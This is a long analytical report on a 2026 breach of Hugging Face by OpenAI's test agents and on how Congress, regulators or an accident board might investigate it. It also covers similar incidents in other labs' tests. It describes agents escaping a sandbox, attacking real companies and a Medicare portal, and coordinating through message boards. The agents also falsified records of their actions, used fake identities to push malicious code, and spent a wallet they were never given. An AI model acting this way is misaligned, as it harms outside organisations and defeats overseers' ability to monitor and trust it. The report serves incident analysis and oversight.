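The signatories' phrase therefore blurs the difference between a task and a way to get credit for it. If the task had required attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI would have ordered the breach. But OpenAI's instructions ruled out other approaches, so the agents disobeyed them.

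The later evidence still supports the signatories on OpenAI's responsibility for the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. The test's designers had estimated that an even larger share, 30 to 40 percent, might be impossible. OpenAI nonetheless gave some agents enough computation to keep trying for days. It also found that the research model had earned rewards during part of its training for getting around restrictions in similar ways, and had come to do so more often. OpenAI did not intend any of this, but it chose the tasks, computing budgets and training that made the breach more likely.

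### The damage

The breach was more extensive than Hugging Face's first disclosure suggested. OpenAI later reported that agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained complete control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code and obtained credentials for its internal network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform.

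Some of the private data belonged to users. Agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, which held material from CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. They also moved some private data into public areas of Hugging Face, in one case as an encrypted archive.

OpenAI overstated one part of the damage in July, when it said the agents had taken solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the security company SOC Prime, explains that network restrictions blocked every attempt to connect to the platform's main database. The agents reached a smaller internal database, which contained the five datasets related to the tests.

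Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, or with the software it distributes. Many developers build on what they download from Hugging Face, so an altered file could have spread to their own products. Dubach rightly cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorized software releases does not show that the agents were unable to change any software. The agents did modify one private code repository and propose a change to it. The proposal was closed without being adopted, and nothing from it reached users.

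The signatories wrote that the breach "affected Modal Labs' customer account", which is close to what OpenAI later described. According to OpenAI, agents took control of the customer's CyberGym application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, without compromising Modal's platform. Earlier in the week of the letter, Public Citizen had used a stronger headline about a "Second Company Compromised", although its statement included Modal's denial.

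The signatories were also right that the agents' activity "extended beyond a single target". They could have put this more strongly, because OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that the breach involved accounts on four outside services. The technical report adds that from July 9 to 13 agents used an account on one unnamed service to store credentials and other files. OpenAI found no sign of harm to that service beyond the use of the account.

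The letter does not mention damage to OpenAI itself, which the company had not yet described. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's network read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools, and may have exposed a small part of its research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

The signatories wrote that the breach was "contained before more significant harm occurred" and that "we may not be as fortunate next time". The later evidence supports the second statement better than the first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on July 13, but the attack had already lost most of its force at about 01:30 Universal Time on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside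 process probably shut the agents down, but they could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking anyone, so probably nobody stopped them on purpose.

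## Whether the breach was an isolated case

The signatories wrote that the breach "should not be viewed as an isolated anomaly". Their only other example was hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, which differed in that people directed the attack. From July 30 on, AI companies and the British government disclosed or confirmed closer parallels, in which models under test had attacked outside systems. Most of those attacks happened before the letter appeared but were not yet public.

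### The espionage campaign

In the version of the letter on Public Citizen's website, the signatories call their example "the GTIG cyber campaign". GTIG stands for Google Threat Intelligence Group, a Google team that tracks hackers. The signatories apparently meant GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it linked to the Chinese state.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the case as misuse. The hackers chose the targets and had Claude do much of the work.

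The campaign is still evidence of what the models can do, since a model that can hack for a spy has the skill to do similar damage unasked. But it is little evidence of whether developers can control their models during tests, which was the problem in July. Developers can fight misuse by vetting customers and closing their accounts. Neither step would have stopped the breach, because OpenAI itself had set the agents to work.

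### Closer parallels

| Models | Who ran the test | What went wrong | Known harm | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude, four incidents | Anthropic, in environments built by a contractor, Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | Break-ins at several organizations, with data and credentials taken | Anthropic searched its records and published the results |
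| Meta's Muse Spark | Irregular, for Meta | The same | A break-in at one company | Press report, then confirmation |
| Google's Gemini | Irregular, for Google | The same | Break-ins at three companies; Google says they did no harm | Press report, then confirmation |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | Agents with permitted internet access went beyond their task | Attacks on real people and projects, all of the serious ones unsuccessful | The institute published a report |
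| An internal OpenAI model (Medicare) | OpenAI | An agent went beyond a research task | Access to non-public data and program files, but apparently no patient records | Australia's prime minister announced it |

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all such tests that day and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

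In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model identified the company as real each time but did not stop.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

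None of the affected organizations had noticed the incidents. Anthropic's first search had also missed some relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

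Anthropic's explanation changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of "model alignment", blaming the test setup more than Claude's behavior. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not change the model's behavior much, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In a simulated version of such a test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models.

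The revised explanation makes these incidents more like the Hugging Face breach, in which many agents continued even though they understood they had no permission. But large differences remain. Each Claude model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, while OpenAI's agents cooperated by the hundreds and tampered with some of their records.

Three other companies had trouble with Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed its case on August 5, and a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Unnamed sources had already revealed the case, and one said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

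OpenAI disclosed a similar case that week. Willison's log of such cases, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), quotes the company's explanation that a fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model then attacked. This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, so the same badly chosen name may have caused both.

Google's models broke into three companies in May. Google knew by July but did not disclose the break-ins until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. It told the newspaper that they did not warrant disclosure, because Gemini had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it determined that a company was real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google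 had until then been one of the few leading AI companies with no such lapse on record.

Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had resolved the problems and was developing new standards for safe testing. Four AI developers had similar accidents, but Irregular was the contractor involved each time, so the accidents are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than four independent failures would be.

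### Agents with permission to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

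In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. The institute's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on human vigilance.

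AISI's partial explanation is that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. One agent left accounts and advice that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had used their message board in a similar way, on a far larger scale. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access with classifiers disabled.

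OpenAI's own list of cases is longer and more varied. After the Hugging Face breach, the company set up a public page for reports of misbehaving agents, which had 19 cases by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). AISI's 19 actions are a separate count. Most of the cases on OpenAI's page date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

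The reported incidents vary widely in seriousness, and not all are break-ins. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes the first six reports, published in September, which included agents that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. In a later report, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An AI grader marked some of that agent's answers correct, which can teach a model to repeat what it did.

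The best documented of OpenAI's cases is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patient records.

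Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and texts that the government released to parliament in November:

- By August 12, OpenAI had documented the breach internally, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs.
- On September 10, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
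- Almost 36 hours later, Services Australia noticed the email in a daily check.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The Australian government therefore shares some of the blame for the last part of the delay, but OpenAI took about four weeks to send the email. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese called the hack "unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

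### How similar the cases are

In nearly all the break-ins, a model attacked someone else's system as a way to complete a task its testers had set. The testers had usually weakened or removed the safeguards that customers' models have, and often learned of the attack only afterward. In these broad terms, the Hugging Face breach was clearly not an isolated case.

The breach was more unusual in how it began. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw to get online. AISI's agents did not have to escape either. Among these cases, only OpenAI's agents had defeated a barrier meant to keep them off the internet, and they had already done so in May. The evidence that other companies' models break out of working sandboxes is therefore weak.

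The incidents had different causes, so they call for different remedies. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so a routine check of the connection might have been enough. OpenAI had tried to cut its agents off and failed. AISI had never tried to, and now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The signatories' broad request for stronger safeguards would cover all these cases, but no single technical rule would have prevented them all.

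### How often it happens

Which cases are known depends heavily on who searched and what they chose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs mainly by reviewing old records. Meta and Google confirmed theirs after journalists learned of them.

Outsiders have also found cases that OpenAI had not disclosed. Two researchers discovered about 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board in May, and The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that the company already knew. OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to others it had shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers then traced agents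 that seemed to be OpenAI's to those sites. These agents had permission to use the web and left public traces, which an intrusion into a private system does not leave.

Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehavior by agents, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of them only because it publishes more.

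Anthropic's first search covered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet and found successful break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI looked at one hard challenge with open access and found unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, mostly because the two organizations counted different things.

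How often agents overstepped also depended on the model. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

For Meta and Google, the number of break-ins is public but not the number of tests. OpenAI's 19 cases include very different behaviors, and the company was still adding cases in October. These figures are not enough to calculate a rate for the industry, and the total number of known cases is best read as a minimum. The figures also don't give a rate for ordinary use, since they come from testing and training. Anthropic thinks the behavior in its four incidents is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but the Medicare agent was only researching health spending.

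## What a congressional investigation could add to earlier inquiries

By September 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had all examined the breach in detail, but none of them could legally compel anyone to hand over evidence. Hugging Face had only its own logs, and OpenAI was judging its own conduct. The METR and Redwood investigators read the agents' reasoning on terms they had agreed with OpenAI, whereas a congressional committee could set its own.

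### The inquiry that OpenAI permitted

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited the three of them back twice in August, which made six days in total. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also asked whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation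 and planned repairs.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards of May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network after July 13. The period included June 27, when on-call staff advised letting the test continue, but the seven questions were about the agents, not the staff. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package service on July 6.

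On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI later calculated that this set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The investigators did not receive a nearly complete set until their third visit, when they learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records of their actions. If the inquiry had ended on July 31 as planned, the public report would probably not have included this finding.

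Three investigators had six days to review some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the breach. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. One described an attempt to get malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

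OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also cut some details about how it had trained and used the internal-only research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they point out in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They stand by those conclusions, but admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

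The investigators still consider the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions, and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The results partly support this view, since the investigators corrected OpenAI's July account of what the agents were seeking. But a company that controls access can decide not to invite anyone next time.

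Before its own inquiry began, METR had called for a more thorough kind of investigation in a proposal published on July 28, which The Decoder summarizes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would try to trace the misbehavior to particular parts of a model's training and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

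| Access that METR recommended | Access that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal-only research model |
| Complete transcripts | A little over 90 percent of the agents' message-board activity from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with about nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

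The investigators therefore got close to what METR wanted for establishing what the agents did during one week in July, but they got almost nothing that would explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way.

### The questions that remained open

On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of House members who sent OpenAI questions. OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by referring them to material that it and others had published. The Next Web (2026) reports that responders now pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" on September 2. He wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the evidence to the public.

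Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had not resolved:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
- whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as one person had told Reuters;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test;
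- how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authority, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone;
- whether OpenAI had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any other government agency;
- the exact instructions and scoring incentives that the agents had received;
- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorized action, and how it knew;
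- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took;
- whether OpenAI would commit to safeguards that guarantee no recurrence, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had them.

Most of these are factual questions that OpenAI could answer from its own files. The company has since partly answered the fourth by publishing 19 cases of misbehaving agents, but the list doesn't show how many others OpenAI found and left out.

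### How Congress investigates

The Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court has treated them as part of the power to make laws since at least 1927, when it ruled in *McGrain v. Daugherty* that legislators need information and a means of compelling people to provide it. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the House and Senate have each given most of their investigative power to their committees. A committee can investigate any matter within its jurisdiction without a vote of the full chamber, and its chair usually decides which matters it takes up.

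An inquiry commonly starts with a letter from the chair asking for documents and answers. Companies have no legal duty to reply, though many do, and the Congressional Research Service describes such informal requests as the main part of most investigations. In a briefing, which is also voluntary, company officials tell members or their staff what happened, usually in private and not under oath. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats announced in August that the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing.

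Hearings are normally public. Witnesses often testify under oath, but in many committees the chair decides whether to require an oath. Members take turns asking questions for a few minutes each. This format works better for a chief executive explaining company policy than for a long technical account.

A deposition is a private interview under oath that committee lawyers can conduct for hours without any member present. Every standing House committee except the Rules Committee can take depositions in the current Congress, as can several in the Senate. Depositions might be more useful than hearings for investigating the breach, because the employees who responded to the June 27 alert could explain their advice in detail, and the committee could check their accounts against one another before calling any executives.

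Lying to a congressional committee's investigation can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath, so the oath matters less than the demand for sworn testimony from chief executives might suggest. Getting an unwilling witness to appear or an unwilling company to open its files is harder, and requires a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents.

#### Who can issue a subpoena

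House rules let committees authorize subpoenas by majority vote or delegate that power to the chair. Almost all have delegated it, and their chairs usually have to notify or consult the ranking member but don't need that member's agreement.

Senate chairs have less freedom to issue subpoenas. Most Senate committees delegate subpoena power to their chairs but may attach conditions, including a role for the ranking member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*. According to the manual, only the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations let the chair issue subpoenas without the ranking member's consent. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of one of that committee's subcommittees have written to OpenAI.

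Under these rules, members of the minority party cannot schedule a hearing or sign a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*), so Democrats had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, for hearings on the AI incidents. Their only independent option is to propose a subpoena at a committee meeting and win over enough of the majority to pass it. This occasionally works, as in July 2025, when three Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

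A letter from a member of the majority party has no legal force by itself either. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could decline to answer them unless a committee issued a subpoena.

#### The legal limits

The Supreme Court requires every congressional investigation to serve a legislative purpose. The subject must be one "on which legislation could be had". Congress may not take over the work of prosecutors and courts. It also may not "expose for the sake of exposure", as the Court put it in *Watkins v. United States* in 1957.

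Courts apply this test generously. A committee doesn't have to name a bill in advance or produce one at the end, and judges generally refuse to examine members' motives. The Supreme Court applied a stricter test in *Trump v. Mazars* in 2020, but that case concerned a president's personal papers.

An inquiry into the breach should easily meet the Supreme Court's requirement that a congressional investigation serve a legislative purpose. The open letter's signatories asked Congress to examine whether the testing of frontier models needs stronger legal safeguards, which almost matches the Court's own description of such a purpose. A committee would have a weaker legal position if it announced that it wanted to prove OpenAI had committed a crime.

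Trade secrets are more of a practical obstacle than a legal one. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for several of its cuts to the METR and Redwood report, but no general rule lets a company withhold a document from Congress because it contains a trade secret. Federal appeals courts have allowed agencies to give companies' trade secrets to congressional committees, presuming that the committees will handle them responsibly.

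Committees still often agree to protections. They can take evidence in closed session and normally need a majority vote to release it. These protections depend on the committee honoring them, because the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to negotiate which training details it hands over and who can read them.

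The Fifth Amendment would let employees refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but OpenAI could not use it to withhold company records.

### From a member's letter to a court order

A member of Congress cannot enforce a request made by letter, as Rep. Casar's request for the agents' logs shows. The August 10 letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly and set an August 24 deadline for answers to its questions. OpenAI replied a week late and did not release the logs. Casar then demanded full answers by September 15, but as a member of the minority, he could do little more than publicize the refusal.

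To go further, Casar would need the support of a committee's chair or majority. If a House chair with jurisdiction over cybersecurity agreed, the chair would probably repeat the request on the committee's behalf and ask OpenAI to preserve its records. The request could end there if OpenAI satisfied the chair with a private briefing or a selection of transcripts.

If not, the chair could issue a subpoena, which would have to specify what counts as "the logs". Agents used part of the package service as their main message board. That part contained about 20 million files and folders, and Wijk and colleagues identified about 1.2 million of them as pieces of messages and shared files. A subpoena for records "related to the attack" would let OpenAI decide what was related, and the records it first selected for the METR and Redwood investigators left out most of the relevant activity. A better subpoena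 would specify dates and systems and require OpenAI to explain how it had searched them.

OpenAI generally could not sue to block a congressional subpoena addressed to it. To contest one, it would have to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal if Congress tried to enforce the subpoena. The company could more easily sue if the committee subpoenaed the same records from another firm that stored them, because courts sometimes let the owner of records challenge a subpoena sent to someone else.

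A House committee cannot enforce a subpoena on its own. House rules allow enforcement only as the full House authorizes or directs, according to *Table of Authorities of House and Senate Committees 118th Congress* (2023), a guide to committee powers from the law firm Gibson Dunn.

One option is to hold the person who refused in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail. The committee reports the refusal, the House votes, and the Speaker sends the case to a federal prosecutor. Under the statute, the prosecutor has a duty to put the case before a grand jury, but the Justice Department claims the discretion not to, so the administration could stop the process even after the House had voted. A conviction would punish the refusal but might not produce the logs.

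The other option is a civil lawsuit asking a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The House can authorize one by a vote or through a small group of its leaders, most of them from the majority party. If OpenAI lost and still refused, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose escalating fines. The Senate has a firmer basis for such lawsuits because a federal statute expressly allows it to bring them. House committees have relied on court rulings instead, and the extent of their authority is still disputed.

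Enforcing a congressional subpoena in court can take months. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising website Backpage, for company documents. Ferrer refused, the Senate voted to sue, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so a House committee that started in the fall of 2026 would not have ten months. A new committee would have to issue the subpoena again. Senate subpoenas do not expire this way because the Senate continues from one Congress to the next.

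Even a complete victory in court would not by itself give Casar the public logs he asked for, because the judge would order OpenAI to deliver them to the committee, which would then decide whether to publish them. The committee would have reason to withhold some, since the logs contain stolen credentials, other people's data and attack methods that somebody could reuse. It might instead publish its findings with short excerpts, much as Wijk and colleagues did, but elected officials would choose the excerpts rather than OpenAI.

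Few disputes go through all these stages, because the prospect of a subpoena is often enough to get a company to negotiate. So a committee chair's letter tends to receive more attention than a minority member's.

### Agencies and accident boards

Like Congress, prosecutors and regulators can demand evidence, and they don't need a majority in either chamber to do it. Attorneys general from 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, warned OpenAI on August 4 that they intended to take "decisive action" (State attorneys general, 2026). California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

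An attorney general can follow an investigation with a lawsuit and seek penalties, which Congress cannot. But attorneys general investigate violations of existing law. If OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 was unwise but legal, an attorney general might have no reason to pursue it, whereas a committee could treat it as evidence of a gap in the law. Agencies also tend to keep their findings confidential until they sue or settle, and a settlement could leave the public with very little explanation of the breach.

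By contrast, an independent federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States to determine their probable cause. It can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and seize records, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, and regulators and companies may reject its recommendations. Federal law bars parties in damages lawsuits from using the board's reports as evidence, so companies and crews have less reason to fear cooperating.

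The board lets the airline and the manufacturer supply engineers because those engineers know the aircraft best. The board directs their work, excludes lawyers and insurers, and writes the conclusions itself. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood was nearly the reverse, because OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could edit the report, while the outsiders contributed analysis.

An accident board for AI would need companies to report incidents promptly and keep detailed records. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, and regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders that survive a crash. After the breach, the investigators had to work with whatever records OpenAI had kept, and they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because their transcripts didn't include them. The Next Web notes that the European Union already requires providers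 of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A board would also need a threshold for opening a case, because many incidents are far less serious than the breach.

The United States had a weaker version of such a board for computer security. The Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. In 2024 it published a highly critical report on how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board had no subpoena power and depended on Microsoft's cooperation. The department dismissed its members in January 2025. A board that Congress established by statute would be harder to dismiss.

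Setting up a permanent AI board would require a new law, funding, and time to recruit specialists, many of whom work for the companies it would investigate. A congressional committee could start investigating the breach at once with its existing powers. It could also question executives about budgets and competitive pressure, subjects that a technical board might avoid. But a committee's priorities can change after an election, and its members may want a dramatic hearing more than an accurate account of the causes.

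### Which gaps compulsion would close

A subpoena would be most useful for finding out what people at OpenAI knew and decided. OpenAI has still not explained the June 27 advice or its response to the message board in May. Internal messages and incident records would probably explain both, and depositions could cover what the records leave out. Even with more time, the METR and Redwood investigators could not have answered these questions under their agreement.

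A committee could check the answers to several items on Casar's list without much technical knowledge. A dated document would show whether OpenAI classified the research model under its Preparedness Framework before the test. The company also has the agents' instructions and knows which government agencies it contacted. Staff could testify under oath about whether anyone disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

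It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has found everything the agents did. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter the board's contents. Wijk and colleagues thought agents had probably not altered the board but could not rule it out. Many transcripts also lack some of the agents' activity. A subpoena would produce the same incomplete records, and a committee would need forensic specialists to compare them with evidence from Hugging Face and other companies.

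Finding the causes of the agents' behavior would require a different kind of expertise. Researchers would have to run the internal-only research model in similar situations and search its training data. OpenAI says even its own researchers can no longer use the model. A committee might force the company to grant access, but congressional lawyers could not run the experiments. Committees can hire consultants, borrow staff from federal agencies, and ask for help from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. They could also recruit METR or a similar group, this time under terms set by Congress. The work would be expensive, judging by the $400,000 in computing that the investigators used for a much narrower inquiry.

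No investigation could provide the guarantee Casar wanted that such a hack would not happen again. OpenAI can promise better safeguards, but experts would have to test whether they work and repeat the tests as the models change.

Delay could also make the evidence harder to get. In a letter published on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, warned that changes OpenAI appeared to be making could hamper similar future investigations (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He called for mandatory independent audits. A committee not yet ready to issue a subpoena could still ask OpenAI to preserve the research model, its training records and the logs from May to July.

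## What Congress did after the letter

Between July 31 and October 29, 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least seven written requests about the breach, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that used the breach as its main example. None of the requests had legal force. Two came from Republican subcommittee chairs, one of whom wrote jointly with a Democrat. The other five came from Democrats, who were in the minority.

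| Date | From | What they wanted from OpenAI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Reps. Andy Ogles (R) and Delia Ramirez (D) | A briefing | As soon as possible |
| August 10 | Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | The agents' logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 |
| September 2 | Casar | Full answers to the same questions | September 15 |
| September 9 | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Answers to seven questions | September 24 |
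| September 9 | Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Answers to 16 questions, plus internal documents | October 1 |
| September 10 | Sen. Chris Van Hollen (D) | Access to information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |
| October 29 | Casar and 19 other House Democrats | Answers to 11 sets of questions and protection for whistleblowers | November 13 |

### The request for a briefing

Ogles, from Tennessee, chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Ramirez, from Illinois, is its ranking member. Their letter to Sam Altman (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is dated the same day as the open letter. They were worried that OpenAI's agents had overcome the controls on them and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

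They also raised a problem that Public Citizen and its allies had not. The safety filters on commercial models can obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face's staff had found, even though attackers can get around the filters. A law that only required stricter filters could obstruct defenders even more.

The two members wrote that they looked forward to working with industry, and they did not ask for documents or sworn testimony. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee announced the briefing request on August 3 and did not mention a reply, though OpenAI could have given the briefing without public notice.

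A group of Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration the next day. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), they cited the breach as a reason the government "cannot be passive" and argued that case-by-case regulation would not be enough. They also warned that inconsistent policy could drive American customers to foreign models, including Chinese ones.

### Three letters from House Democrats

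On August 10, Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and dozens of other Democrats sent separate letters to Speaker Mike Johnson, OpenAI and Anthropic.

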